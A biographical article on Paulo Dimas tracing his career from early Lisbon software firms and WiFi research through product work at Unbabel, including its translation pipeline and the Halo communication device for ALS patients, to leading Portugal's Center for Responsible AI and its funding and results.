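# Paulo Dimas: his career from Lisbon software companies to Unbabel and the Center for Responsible AI

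## Education and early companies, to 2015

Paulo Dimas is a Portuguese product designer and entrepreneur who heads the Center for Responsible AI ("the Center"), a consortium of Portuguese start-ups, research centres and large companies. The Portuguese press interviews him about artificial intelligence in that role, as in Business IT's *«Estamos a introduzir máquinas para substituir o trabalho repetitivo cognitivo»* (roughly, "We are introducing machines to replace repetitive cognitive work").

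Dimas came to the Center for Responsible AI from Unbabel, a translation company with roots in Lisbon that combined machine translation with human editors. TransPerfect, a competitor, bought Unbabel in August 2025. The Center uses "responsible AI" to mean AI that is fair and explainable, protects private data and uses energy sparingly. *The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha and colleagues, 2024), a short paper Dimas co-wrote, reports that part of the Center's money came from the Recovery and Resilience Plan (PRR), Portugal's programme for spending EU pandemic recovery funds.

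Dimas joined Unbabel in 2015, more than twenty years after he finished university. Most of the public information about the years between comes from two online career profiles, one on The Org and one on me.sh, titled *Paulo Dimas*. They agree on most of the jobs, but both probably draw on a single CV that he wrote, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Neither profile dates any job before Unbabel, though The Org seems to list them latest first, which gives a rough order.

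On a slide from 2024, Dimas named the technology waves he had worked through: the PC, multimedia, the web, the smartphone and AI. Some of his jobs clearly fit one of these waves, but placing the others takes guesswork.

### Instituto Superior Técnico and the first jobs

Dimas studied at Instituto Superior Técnico, an engineering school in Lisbon, and finished in 1993, according to The Org. Neither profile site names his subject. A speaker biography that the analyst firm KuppingerCole published for a 2007 conference, eight years before he joined an AI company, gives his background as interaction design (the design of how people operate a product) and artificial intelligence.

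The same biography credits him with 20 years of experience. Counting back from 2007 puts the start of his career around 1987, six years before the graduation date. He may have worked while he studied, or the figure may have been rounded up. Student work is plausible because me.sh lists him as co-founder and vice-president of Junitec, a student company at the institute, although The Org does not list that role.

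His first employer after that seems to have been SoftAidia. The Org lists him there as director of product, and me.sh lists him as production director. Those are different jobs in most software companies, and the most likely explanation is that both are translations of one Portuguese title. He then became chief technology officer of Neurónio, and then development director at Tribal DDB Lisboa, the Lisbon office of the advertising group DDB's digital agency.

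It is unclear what SoftAidia and Neurónio sold. me.sh adds only generic praise to each job, and The Org lists only the titles. If the order is right, the two companies would belong to the PC, multimedia or early web years on his slide, and Tribal DDB to the web years. According to KuppingerCole's biography, before 2007 he had led teams of designers and engineers on projects for large media and telecom companies, but it does not link those projects to a particular employer.

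He is next listed as a user experience designer at Ubiquity.org. Neither profile includes a description of Ubiquity.org. The title marks a change from running development to designing how a product should behave for its users, and most of his later jobs also focused on design.

### Tracking laptops through a building

By 2007 Dimas was also an invited researcher at the Design Studio of his old school, according to KuppingerCole. A study from the same year of how people use a university building lists a Paulo Dimas as third author, with an address at IN+, the school's centre for innovation and technology policy research.

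This is very probably the same man. me.sh lists research at "Instituto Superior Técnico/In" in the same career as Unbabel, and "In" looks like "IN+" with the last character missing. An author page in a computer science bibliography, *Paulo Dimas*, also groups the 2007 study with five papers from 2019 to 2024, including the one on the Center. Such bibliographies can merge people who share a name, so the me.sh entry is better evidence.

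In *Measurability, Representation and Interpretation of Spatial Usage in Knowledge-Sharing Environments*, Heitor, Tomé and colleagues examined whether a campus WiFi network could replace observation and questionnaires, the usual ways of studying how people use a building. They used FLUX*, a platform that recorded every five minutes which devices each WiFi antenna detected. Dimas had co-written both of the earlier papers that the team cited for FLUX*, one of them for a 2006 networking conference in Amsterdam, so the platform was probably his main contribution to the study.

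The team chose the Civil Engineering and Architecture building, which had 18 of the campus's 158 antennas. FLUX* logged 553,759 traces from 2,683 devices there during a period of classes and exams. Each trace records that an antenna detected a device, which gives the device's location. When a second antenna detects the same device within a set time, the two traces form a "flow", a movement from one part of the building to another.

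A device can switch antennas while its owner sits still. In open space an antenna's signal covered an area about a hundred metres across, but walls distorted that area, and the nine-metre-high main atrium let signals spill from one floor to the next. So the researchers walked through the building with a WiFi device and mapped where each antenna could be picked up. They used the maps to make a table showing, for each pair of antennas and each direction, the probability that a switch meant a real movement. This probability was below 1 where the two coverage areas overlapped. They did not count switches more than 24 hours apart.

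They also grouped the rooms by use. Devices stayed an average of 58 minutes in spaces for creating knowledge, such as researchers' offices, and 30 minutes in classrooms and in social spaces like the cafeteria. Most of the movement inside the building involved the computer lab, the students' common room and the atrium.

Heitor and colleagues then compared the WiFi data with a space syntax analysis, which measures how directly each space in a building connects to the rest. The busiest areas were well connected. This is the least reliable of the results because the antennas were mostly in corridors and atriums, so some of the match may reflect where the equipment was. The team checked the FLUX* data against direct observation of WiFi users and said its main difficulty was matching antenna coverage to rooms. The data also describe students far better than staff, who mostly used the wired network.

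### TimeBI and Wizi

The companies Dimas started in these years also dealt with where people are and how they get around. According to the 2007 biography, he co-founded TimeBI, a start-up working on "time prediction and optimization technology for real time mobility services". Its application, time2me, was "mobile social software" meant to save city residents time.

time2me was a social phone application meant to help city dwellers waste less time, presumably by estimating how long things would take and helping them plan accordingly. KuppingerCole's biography does not explain how the predictions worked, what users shared with each other, how many people used the product, or whether it had been released.

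Wizi is much better documented, at least as a product. The Org lists Dimas as Wizi's co-founder and chief executive. A phone application with that name existed by April 2009, when an account called wizi (2009) announced a BlackBerry version on a users' forum. It offered a choice of two map services and a button to add an address or GPS coordinates to a text message.

Windows Central's review, *Wizi*, describes how the Windows phone version worked. The application opened a map and dropped a pin on the user's position, which it worked out from GPS, the nearest mobile mast and nearby WiFi. The user could move the pin or search for an address. Wizi then put a short web link to the location in a text message, and the recipient could tap the link to see the place on a map without needing the application.

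Registered users could also have a permanent link containing their name. Because anyone who typed the name could follow that person's location, Wizi let members choose how long their location stayed visible or hide it altogether. The reviewer found the application useful but wanted to send locations by email as well as by text. Windows Central's *Marketplace Spotlight* reported that a later version allowed this, in a comparison with a rival service, Glympse.

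Two links in this account remain unconfirmed. Neither article names Wizi's founders or country, so the match between the application and Dimas's company is based on an unusual name, the right period and the right kind of product, which is decent evidence but not proof.

It is also unclear whether TimeBI and Wizi were one company under two names, as no source connects them. Dimas co-founded both, and both made phone software for people on the move. The 2007 biography mentions TimeBI but not Wizi, while both career profiles mention Wizi but not TimeBI. A change of name would explain this, but TimeBI could also have been a failed start-up that Dimas later dropped from his CV.

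### MobiComp and Microsoft

The evidence points against Dimas having co-founded the mobile software company MobiComp and gone on to work at Microsoft, which would have had to happen in these same years.

MobiComp started in 2000 in Braga, in northern Portugal. It sold mobile operators a service that backed up the data on customers' phones and another that ran news along the bottom of an idle screen. Microsoft announced on June 26, 2008 that it was buying the company. That day, The Next Web's *Microsoft to buy Portugese mobile data company MobiComp* (2008) named three founders: Carlos Oliveira, Gastão Taveira and António Murta. eWeek quoted Oliveira as co-founder and chief executive, and Banco de Portugal's biography of him, *Carlos Nuno Oliveira*, also credits him with founding the company in 2000. None of these three sources mentions Dimas.

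His own record also suggests that he did not move from MobiComp to Microsoft. A year before the sale, he appeared at a conference as co-founder of a different start-up, with a research post in Lisbon. The Org and me.sh together list ten companies and organisations from before Unbabel, some obscure, but neither MobiComp nor Microsoft. They include a board seat at Iduka, so a company that Microsoft bought is unlikely to have been left out by oversight. People who did make that move tend to mention it. The software architect in AgileConnection's *Luis Miguel Carvalho* went from MobiComp to a Microsoft team after the purchase, and his short biography includes both.

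Two shorter biographies, CMU Portugal's *Paulo Dimas* (2022) and Encontro Ciência's *Paulo Dimas*, introduce Dimas as a successful entrepreneur but name no company he started. Since they omit Wizi, their omission of MobiComp is not evidence for or against his connection to it.

Without dates for his early jobs, a brief spell as an employee or consultant at either company cannot be ruled out. But the claim that he co-founded MobiComp conflicts with a list of founders printed on the day of the announcement, and without a first-hand source supporting it, there is no good reason to believe it.

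### The last companies before Unbabel

me.sh lists Dimas as co-founder and chief executive of Facesin, which The Org does not list, but does not describe what the company made. Both sites list him as a board member of Iduka, and neither describes its business.

Dimas co-founded Beyond NewsGen, where, according to The Org, he managed content management projects for the media industry. These presumably involved the systems newsrooms use to write, store and publish articles. The description on me.sh, that the company used technology to "enhance news generation", reads like a guess from its name. The Org's version is more specific and fits the media clients in his 2007 biography.

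In September 2015 he became head of product at Unbabel, which then had a team of 12, according to the biography in *Wednesdays@DEI* (2024), the notice for a talk he gave at Instituto Superior Técnico, where he had studied.

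## Product work at Unbabel, 2015 to 2022

Dimas joined Unbabel about two years after Vasco Pedro, João Graça and three others founded it in 2013. The company had already gone through the American start-up programme Y Combinator. Dimas later rose from head of product to vice president of product innovation, though The Org gives no date for the promotion. By November 2022 he was also leading Unbabel Labs, a small team that tried out new products. CMU Portugal's 2022 biography describes the team as "driven by first principles and fast experimentation" and adds that he spread good product practice to other teams.

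Unbabel's team page lists André Martins as vice president of research and Graça as chief technology officer, so Dimas ran neither the company's research nor its engineering. The biography for his 2024 talk, *Center for Responsible AI*, credits his products with driving growth through three funding rounds worth over $100 million, and says he helped Unbabel into the top three of Fast Company's 2020 list of innovative enterprise companies. Unbabel had grown from 12 people to more than 200 by September 2019, so he shares the credit for the growth and the ranking with many others.

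### How Unbabel translated a message

Unbabel's main customers were companies that had to answer support requests in many languages. Machine translation was cheap and fast but not good enough for them, and professional translators were slow and expensive. The conference slides *Combining Crowd and AI to scale professional-quality translation* (Graça, 2018) describe how Unbabel combined machine and human translation.

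Suppose a Portuguese customer emails a company whose support staff speak only English. Unbabel translates the email into English, and an agent writes back something like "Hey there, I'm sorry about that!" The reply then goes through these steps:

1. Software looks for the text in a translation memory, a store of earlier translations. If it finds nothing, it sends the reply to a machine translation system, preferably one adapted to that company's own messages. A second program corrects errors automatically.
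2. Quality estimation predicts how good the result is without a human translation to compare it with. Graça's example output was "Hey lá, eu sou pesaroso sobre aquele!", a word-for-word rendering that no Portuguese speaker would write. Of its nine words and punctuation marks, five got the label "bad".
3. A translation with a high score goes straight to the customer. This one would score badly, so a human editor would rewrite it.
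4. The system evaluates the edited text again before the customer receives it.

Unbabel also used the editors' corrections to train its software. Each finished job produced the original text, the machine translation and the final version, and comparing the machine translation with the final version gave the company examples of bad and good translation. Its editing tool recorded key presses, mouse clicks and times, so the company could see an editor delete "es" from a Spanish sentence and type "sea".

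Unbabel tested new editors when they signed up and rated them on training tasks. Only the best-rated editors received paid customer work, which the system assigned partly by topic, rating and deadline. The size of this community is unclear, since Graça gave 50,000 users on one slide and more than 100,000 translators on another.

He measured translation quality with MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a score based on the number and severity of errors. On customer support messages, older statistical machine translation scored about 50, neural translation 65 and a system adapted to the customer 80. Professional quality was 94, the same score he gave Unbabel's edited replies, which were delivered in 20 minutes. These are the company's own figures, but they show why it still needed editors in 2018.

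### Unbabel Chat and the Labs method

Because twenty minutes is far too long to wait in a live chat, though fine for an email, Unbabel Chat sent the machine's translation straight to the reader without an editor's review. Editors instead helped train the translation engine. Graça's slides appear to give chat messages a quality score of 90 and a delivery time of two minutes.

Dimas's 2024 slides date the idea to 2016 and production to 2018. Graça's talk fits those dates, since by March 2018 the product had its final name and was part of the company's sales pitch. Unbabel also built it into software that support teams already used. According to SalesTech Star's *Unbabel and Intercom Partner to Provide Multilingual Messaging*, an app for the messaging platform Intercom let agents read and answer chats in their own language and supported up to 28 languages. SalesTech Star's *Unbabel and Zendesk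 Announce Chat Integration to Remove Pain Points* reported a similar integration with the customer service platform Zendesk.

Dimas, the only source for the figure, puts the traffic at 2.5 million messages a month. That is about one message a second around the clock, which would have been very hard to edit by hand at chat speed.

As head of product, Dimas would have been responsible for deciding what Unbabel Chat did and who it was for, while the translation engines came from Graça's and Martins's side of the company. It is not clear who had the idea for the product.

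The product illustrates the method Dimas describes well. He starts from what AI has just made possible, which here was probably neural translation good enough to send without an editor. He then aims for a tenfold improvement over what exists. Going from 20 minutes to two is a tenfold improvement, though it may not have been his target.

Next he asks what job the customer needs done. A company with foreign customers wants translation so that it can answer people while they are still in the chat. Companies usually did this by hiring agents for each language.

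Finally, he tests early versions with three to five reference customers, companies that try the product and can later vouch for it. The tests cover four things:

- **Value:** whether customers want the product enough to choose it.
- **Usability:** whether their staff can work out how to use it.
- **Feasibility:** whether the engineers can build it.
- **Viability:** whether it makes sense as a business.

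Most of this is ordinary product management. Starting from the technology is more distinctive, since product teams often begin with a customer's complaint and look for the technology afterwards. This approach risks building something nobody needs. The three to five reference customers are meant to reveal that early, but they are too few to show how large the market is.

### The 2019 quality estimation win

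Unbabel's best-known research result from these years was winning the 2019 quality estimation contest at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT19 Translation Quality Estimation Shared Task* (Kepler, Trénous and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning systems. The paper has eight authors, including Martins but not Dimas.

Entrants had to label individual words as good or bad and predict how much editing a whole sentence would need. They also had to find errors in complete Amazon reviews translated from English into French.

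In earlier systems of this kind, a predictor learned to guess each word of a translation from the original sentence and the surrounding words, and an estimator used what the predictor had learned to estimate the translation's quality. Kepler and colleagues replaced the predictor with BERT and XLM, language models that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. They then combined many systems, 28 of them for English to German, and gave more weight to those that did best on practice data.

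On English to Russian, their sentence scores had a 59% correlation with the correct ones, where 100% would be perfect. The second-best entry was about six points behind, and the organisers' baseline scored 26%. On English to German they reached 57%, about two and a half points ahead. These were clear wins, but with correlations under 60%, the best system available still misjudged many sentences.

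Unbabel's press release, printed by socPub as *Unbabel announced as the world leader in translation quality at WMT19* (2019), overstated the win by presenting it as proof that the company was the leading translation service. The contest measured how well systems predict translation quality, so a company whose own translations were mediocre could still win.

Unbabel kept its research lead. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023), Unbabel and Instituto Superior Técnico reported ranking first in all the multilingual tasks of the 2023 contest. Their best systems beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, by a wide margin at scoring sentences and roughly matched it at locating errors.

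### Papers Dimas co-wrote

Dimas co-authored several papers on attempts to turn this research into products. The first, *Unbabel Talk* (Bernardo, Giquel and colleagues, 2019), describes the phone app of that name, which sent voice messages across languages. The app turned speech into text and sent the text through Unbabel's translation process. Quality estimation, a human editor or both checked the translation, and the app then read it aloud in a synthetic voice.

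The first version had standard male and female voices. The team was still working on voice morphing. It was also working on letting editors correct the transcript, since a misheard word would otherwise carry through into the translation. Unbabel (2019) showed the app at a speech technology conference in Graz that September and promised an App Store release "soon", but it is unclear whether that happened.

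The MAIA project, which ran from April 2020 to April 2023, again focused on customer service chat. Unbabel led it with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and two Portuguese research institutes, INESC-ID and Instituto de Telecomunicações. In *Project MAIA*, Graça, Dimas and colleagues (2020) wrote that existing systems needed too much data and computing power, translated each sentence without regard to the rest of the conversation, and lacked empathy when something unexpected came up.

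The plan was to keep a human agent in charge and have AI assist. The translation system would use facts from earlier in the chat, such as the customer's gender, which affects grammar in many languages. The agent would see suggested answers and an indicator of the customer's mood. A separate model would estimate whether the conversation was going well, extending quality estimation from sentences to whole conversations.

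The paper came out at the start of the project, so it has aims and a mock-up of the screen but no results. The team planned to test prototypes for feasibility, usability and viability in "Customer Discovery Programs" and to sign up reference customers. This plan closely matches Dimas's own account of product work, so he probably contributed it.

The last of these papers, *Cultural Transcreation with LLMs as a new product* (Silva, Wu and colleagues, 2024), appeared after the Center had begun funding such work. Dimas is the last of its ten authors. It is about emails that are correctly translated but sound rude. An English-speaking agent wrote a reply and pressed a "Rephrase" button, and GPT-4 rewrote it in English to suit Japanese, Korean or Chinese customs before it was machine-translated. The agent did not need to know anything about the customer's culture, because the team had put guidance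 from native speakers and former residents into the prompts.

The team first checked that rephrased English still translated well. They ran about 1,000 passages through six translation systems, and the translations averaged about 88 on the MQM scale for Japanese and Korean and 94 for Chinese. Three customers then tried the product, which rephrased around 300 emails in the first three weeks. More than half were for Japan, and about 8% of the results were not culturally appropriate. The team found no critical errors. Typical failures were unnatural phrases and badly formatted greetings.

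The pilot was promising, but the company was judging its own product. Silva and colleagues did not report whether recipients liked the emails better, which paying customers would care about most.

### Halo

Halo is the project most closely tied to Dimas, although the idea came from Pedro. A Mensagem (2023) reports that during a dull meeting in 2016, Pedro wished he could answer messages without typing. Dimas liked the idea and led the work as a side project, with interns and part-timers. The article's writer had organised demonstrations of Halo, so its enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but it is specific about who did what.

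The team first tried to read brain signals with EEG (electrodes on the scalp) but found them too noisy. They switched to electromyography, which detects the electrical activity of muscles. Progress stayed slow until about 2021, when Dimas pressed Pedro for more people and money. He then made Halo part of the consortium that became the Center.

By 2023 the purpose had become medical. ALS is a motor neurone disease that gradually takes away movement and often speech. Many patients communicate with an eye tracker, a camera that follows their gaze as they pick out letters on a screen. This method is slow, and the tracker can need recalibrating when the light changes.

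Farinha, who was research manager at Unbabel Labs, showed the parts of Halo in a lecture (*An Unbabel spin-off*, 2025). A phone app listens to the conversation and turns it into text. A language model then writes several possible answers, using an "AI persona", the team's name for a database of the wearer's preferences, relationships and past conversations. The wearer hears the options through headphones and accepts one by tensing a muscle. The app speaks the answer in a copy of the wearer's voice, or sends it as a text message.

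The muscle signal only selects an answer, and the words come from the language model. Early press coverage made the process sound like mind reading. SlashGear's *This New AI Technology Could Give You Almost Telepathic Communication Abilities* described Pedro thinking of the phrase "black coffee" and his arm muscles responding in a way the device could interpret.

This makes Halo fast but is also its main weakness. With the headband, wearers can only accept or reject what the model offers, so they may settle for an answer that is only close to what they meant. Mindstone's *Halo*, a transcript of a talk about the project, describes a version for eye trackers that partly solves this by letting users edit a suggestion or write their own. The system keeps the corrections to improve later suggestions.

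In May 2024 Luís Oliveira became the first ALS patient to demonstrate Halo in public, at the United Nations' AI for Good summit, according to INESC-ID's *PRR Projects*. He had lost his speech in early 2023. Dimas typed questions, and Oliveira answered by moving an eyebrow under a headband with sensors. The team had rebuilt his voice from recorded messages, and he cried when he heard it. He has since died. Halo won an innovation prize from the Portuguese technology magazine Exame Informática in 2024, INESC-ID's *Restoring Voices* reported.

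By early 2025 some families were using Halo at home, though it still had bugs, and the partner hospital in Porto did not have it yet. Farinha was considering a subscription of €100 a month and estimated the ALS market in Europe and the United States at 70,000 users. She also said Halo was faster than eye tracking, but gave no measurements.

Brain implants have since gone further in restoring speech. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported that researchers at the University of California, Davis, had turned a 46-year-old patient's brain signals directly into speech with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A reanalysis found that 94% of the words were intelligible. Unlike Halo's headband, such a system lets patients choose their own words, but it requires brain surgery and is still experimental.

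## Founding and leading the Center for Responsible AI, 2022 to 2025

The Center for Responsible AI began as Unbabel's bid for public money. Business IT reported that the company presented the consortium, which was competing for PRR funds, in March 2022. The presentation probably took place at the Responsible AI Forum that Unbabel held in Lisbon on March 22. According to the law firm Vieira de Almeida (VdA), its partner Magda Cocco took part in a round table there. The firm later joined the consortium.

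The consortium won €51.27 million in grants in 2022, according to ECO News' *Sword Health proposed to take over leadership of Unbabel's AI consortium* (2025). The money came from the PRR's Mobilising Agendas, a scheme that pays groups of companies and research institutions to develop new products together. IAPMEI, Portugal's agency for competitiveness and innovation, coordinates the scheme.

### How Dimas came to head the Center

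Unbabel announced the Center in November 2022, during the Web Summit technology conference. Dimas, then the company's vice president of innovation, spoke for the project in the press release (Unbabel, 2022). The Org lists him as the Center's chief executive from April 2023, and no other career profile gives a date.

On May 17, 2023, Unbabel named the Center's governing bodies and put Dimas on the executive committee. Unbabel's announcement, *Responsible artificial intelligence in Portugal appoints board* (2023), gives only his Unbabel job title but lists his colleague Nuno André as the Center's financial director. Dimas may have become chief executive slightly later than April, or the press office may have left the title out.

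Nobody seems to have published an account of how Dimas became chief executive. Unbabel said the consortium's members took part in electing the governing bodies, but it did not explain the voting rules, name any other candidates or say who appointed the chief executive. The most likely explanation is that Unbabel led the consortium, and Dimas ran the company's small innovation team and had already been the project's public voice for six months.

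His title is also easy to misread. In *Portugal: AI consortium has 18 products* (2026), the Portuguese news agency Lusa described him as chief executive of a non-profit association called the Center for Responsible AI, and as spokesperson for the consortium of the same name. A company has always formally led the consortium and answered to IAPMEI for the grant, so Dimas could stay on when Unbabel gave up that role after its sale.

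### The governing bodies

Unbabel named sixteen people to four bodies in May 2023:

| Body | Members |
|---|---|
| General Council | José Moura (chair), Carnegie Mellon University; Arlindo Oliveira, Instituto Superior Técnico; Cristina Fonseca, Zendesk; Pedro Bizarro, Feedzai; Vasco Pedro, Unbabel |
| Executive Committee | Paulo Dimas, Unbabel; André Eiras dos Santos, Sword Health; André Martins, Instituto de Telecomunicações; Nuno André, Unbabel |
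| Scientific Council | Isabel Trancoso, INESC-ID; António Damásio, Brain and Creativity Institute; Francisco Pereira, US National Institute of Mental Health; Pedro Saleiro, Feedzai |
| Ethics Council | Helena Moniz, European Association for Machine Translation; Pedro Conceição, United Nations Development Programme; Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI |

These are well-known people for a new Portuguese organisation, and several didn't work for any member company. But three of the four people on the executive committee worked for Unbabel, more than the table suggests, because Martins was also its vice president of research.

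The ethics council was not wholly separate from Unbabel either. Moniz gave an Unbabel email address when she co-wrote the 2024 paper on the project with Dimas. Técnico, her university, lists her on the executive board rather than the ethics council, so she may have changed roles, or one of the two lists may be wrong. Unbabel did not publish any of the bodies' powers, so it is unclear whether the ethics council could block a product or only comment on it.

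### Members, and the claim to be the largest

The consortium had 25 members at its launch. Eleven were start-ups, including two "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion): Feedzai, which detects financial fraud, and Sword Health, which provides remote physiotherapy. The other nine were Unbabel, Apres, Automaise, Emotai, NeuralShift, Priberam, Visor.ai, YData and YooniK.

Eight research centres from Lisbon, Porto and Coimbra joined them, including INESC-ID and the Champalimaud Foundation, and so did Vieira de Almeida. The last five members joined mainly to use the products: the drug maker BIAL, the São João hospital in Porto, the private hospital group Luz Saúde, the hotel group Pestana and the retailer Sonae.

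Membership changed slightly afterwards. Apres was no longer on the list by May 2023, and YooniK became Youverse. Other counts are much lower. INESC-ID gives 14 partners, and ECO News named 12 members. They may have counted only those with a large share of the funding, but neither gives a reason. The ECO News list is incomplete, since it omits Vieira de Almeida, which has its own grant.

Dimas said at the launch that Unbabel and its partners were creating "the largest Center for Responsible AI in the world". In the same press release, Unbabel called it the largest consortium "ever dedicated to Responsible AI". The company did not say whether it was measuring size by money, members or researchers, and did not compare the Center with any other organisation.

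The claim is also hard to test because "responsible AI" is a label that organisations choose for themselves, and many institutes do similar work on fairness or privacy under other names. A budget of €78 million is large for the field, so the claim could be true among groups that use that exact label. Unbabel soon weakened the claim. By May 2023 it was calling the Center "one of the largest centres", which is more credible, and Instituto Superior Técnico uses nearly the same phrase on its project page.

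### Who pays

About two thirds of the €78 million is public money, although Unbabel presented it as an investment by the consortium. In May 2026, Mais Transparência, the Portuguese state's spending portal, listed a grant of €51.49 million, slightly more than the original award, and no loans. A project sheet from INESC-ID gives the total budget as €77.7 million, which leaves roughly €26 million for the members to fund themselves.

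The share of investment covered by public grants varies widely among members. Sword Health planned to invest €17 million and expected to get €8.4 million, or about half, back in grants. Vieira de Almeida's grant covers about three quarters of its €685,312 investment, according to the firm's project sheet.

Lisbon received €27.76 million and Porto €12.08 million, together 77% of the grant. Ílhavo, Coimbra and Braga received between €2 million and €4.3 million each. One of the project's official aims was "territorial cohesion", which in Portugal usually means spreading investment beyond Lisbon and Porto. The project did little for that aim, which is unsurprising given where the start-ups and laboratories are.

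### Product pods and research projects

The Center divides its work into product pods and longer research projects. In each pod, a start-up and a research centre build one product with a company that will use it. The start-up brings a technical problem blocking the product, the researchers work on the problem, and the company tests the result. Henriques and colleagues wrote that the aim was to shorten the time it takes to get research from the laboratory to market.

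Unbabel's own pod, for example, worked on high-risk translation. A mistranslated dose in a clinical trial document could hurt someone, so companies cannot rely on ordinary machine translation for such texts. Unbabel wanted a system safe enough for them and argued that fewer errors could also speed up vaccine trials. In one of the project's research papers, Nuno Guerreiro, Martins and others described xCOMET, a program that scores a translation and identifies individual errors in it. Human reviewers could use such a tool to find the passages that need checking.

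The research projects deal with problems that may have no immediate market. They cover energy-efficient AI, privacy, fairness and explainability, language technology for human-machine interaction, and multilingual conversation. One official goal was to develop a way to certify how much energy AI uses. That work probably led to Green Score, a Center product concerned with the energy efficiency of AI models.

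The design depends on the start-ups choosing good problems. It gives researchers real users early and suits Dimas's habit of testing ideas with a few reference customers. But a pilot with a friendly partner is easier to get than a sale. Dimas made much the same complaint in a second interview, Lusa's *Portugal: State calls for tender not aimed at startups* (2026), calling it "a curse" that most public calls for proposals, especially in health, suit large consultancies better than start-ups. This matters because health was the most important of the Center's three sectors, ahead of retail and tourism.

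### PCARE

In the PCARE pod, the language technology company Priberam and two hospitals aim to speed up patient discharges. One is presumably São João, where Dimas says Priberam's product is in use. The other may belong to Luz Saúde or to the Champalimaud Foundation, which does research and runs a cancer hospital in Lisbon.

A patient who is well enough to go home may still have to wait while a doctor reads through their record and writes a discharge note, which summarises the diagnosis and treatment and explains what should happen next. Priberam says in *Bring the focus back to your patients* that doctors spend about 45% of their time on electronic health records.

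Priberam appears to sell the pod's result as Priberam Care. One part helps doctors create discharge notes. Another finds the documents in a patient's record that are relevant to choosing ICD-10 codes, the World Health Organization's standard codes for diagnoses, which hospitals use for statistics and payment. A third assists during consultations so the doctor can pay attention to the patient.

For the Center, responsible AI in this case means that a hospital can run all the models on its own premises, so patient records don't have to leave the building. It also means that a person can check whether a code is right, because the coding tool points to documents. This would be much harder if the software produced only the code.

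Dimas told Lusa that the product had doubled doctors' productivity in coding clinical records. He did not mention how many doctors used it or whether they made more mistakes, and Priberam does not seem to have published a trial of it.

This result also differs from the pod's original aim. Hospitals normally code a stay after the patient has left, so faster coding saves staff time but doesn't free beds sooner. To show that PCARE speeds up discharges, Priberam or the hospitals would need to measure how long patients wait to leave after a doctor decides to send them home, and no such figure is public.

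In Sword Health's pilot at São João, about 200 patients recovering from surgery or a stroke did physiotherapy at home, and Dimas said they waited 97% less time for it. The company then extended the pilot to Cova da Beira, in the interior, where he said some patients who had faced a two-year wait started within 10 days. If the figures are right, these are large improvements in access to care, but he gave no results on whether the patients recovered as well as they would have in a clinic.

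### Targets and results

Unbabel set most of the targets at the launch, and the 2024 paper gave a progress report. The nearest thing to a final account is what Dimas told Lusa in July 2026, just after the project's end date:

| Measure | Target | Mid-2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products | 21 | 18 pods | about 18 products, plus Green Score |
| Skilled jobs | 215 | 163 | no figure |
| Master's degrees and doctorates | 132 | 40 in progress | 94 master's students, 45 doctoral students |
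| Investment | €78 million | €19 million | €66 million (to March 31) |
| Patents | 20 | 10 applications filed or in preparation | 25 |

The Center's mid-2024 figures look strongest for jobs and pods. It had filled three quarters of the planned jobs and formed 18 pods, though these were teams and not necessarily products. It had spent about a quarter of the budget.

How far behind that was depends on when the project started. Henriques and colleagues called it a 39-month project but dated it from October 2021 to December 2025, which is 51 months. A start in October 2022, just before the launch, would give exactly 39. The official start date was probably set early so that members could claim earlier costs, with most of the work beginning a year later. Even counting from October 2022, the Center had used just over half its time by June 2024.

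The members spent another €47 million in the 21 months to March 2026, at more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Dimas put completion at 87% and expected it to pass 90% once the June figures were in.

The product count ended slightly short of its target. The count is also generous, because the Center's aim, according to the 2024 paper, was to "create or leverage" products, which could include ones that companies were already building. NeuralShift is more clearly new. Dimas said it "basically started" at the Center, was growing tenfold a year and was approaching €1 million in annual revenue, with help from Vieira de Almeida and INESC-ID.

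The degree figures total 139, above the target, but the mix differs from the plan in Priberam's *NextGenAI*, which was about 50 doctorates and 80 master's degrees. According to Lusa's English text, all 45 doctoral students finished their doctorates. That seems unlikely, because only 40 students were working towards either degree in 2024 and doctorates usually take at least three years. Some students may have joined the project late in their studies, or the translation may be loose. It is safer to read the figures as the number of students who took part.

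Dimas also said that these students stay in Portugal, which was a major aim. He did not say how many do, and he acknowledged in the other interview that Portuguese salaries are still lower than those abroad.

The 25 patents are probably applications as well, since the plan was to file 20 and patent offices often take years to decide. Dimas credited Sword Health with most of them, so this success for the project reflects the strength of one large company more than that of the pods as a whole.

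Most of the commercial results are still to come. Dimas expected the products to bring in €39 million in 2027, an average of about €2 million each, and said "we are already seeing a return on this investment". A revenue forecast for the following year is weak evidence of a current return. He also did not separate new revenue from sales the companies would have made anyway.

Unbabel's launch target was €250 million in exports by 2030, while the members' project sheets list €217 million. Even if the members export everything they sell in 2027, they would still need about €70 million a year in exports over the following three years to meet the target, which would take very fast growth. This assumes that the €250 million is a running total and that they earned little before 2027.

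### The extension and the payments

The project was due to end in December 2025, but its official end date moved to June 30, 2026. By February 2026, Sword Health had replaced Unbabel as consortium leader, a change the Center had requested from IAPMEI after TransPerfect bought Unbabel.

Official payment records broadly support Dimas's statement that more than €20 million of the investment was private. The state had paid out €42.71 million, or 82.9% of the grant, by May 19, 2026. Subtracting that from the €66 million invested by the end of March leaves about €23 million. The match is only rough because the dates differ and grants are not always paid when the money is spent.

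The records confirm where the money went, but they don't show whether the products work. There seems to be no public independent evaluation of the Center's results, nor any substantial outside criticism that the Center has had to answer. Mais Transparência lists the project's evaluation score as 0.0, but this almost certainly means that no score was entered, because the score is for the original application, and an application with no points would not have won €51 million.

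Unbabel was the largest recipient. By late August 2025 it had received €14.13 million, compared with €6.57 million for Sword Health and €2.38 million for Priberam, according to ECO News. A year later the official figure for Unbabel was lower, at €13.29 million of a €14.83 million grant (Mais Transparência's *UNBABEL UNIPESSOAL, LDA* (2026)). There is no public explanation for the difference of about €840,000, though the company may have paid some money back or the state may have corrected its accounts.

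## The sale of Unbabel and his public views on jobs and AI rules, 2024 to 2026

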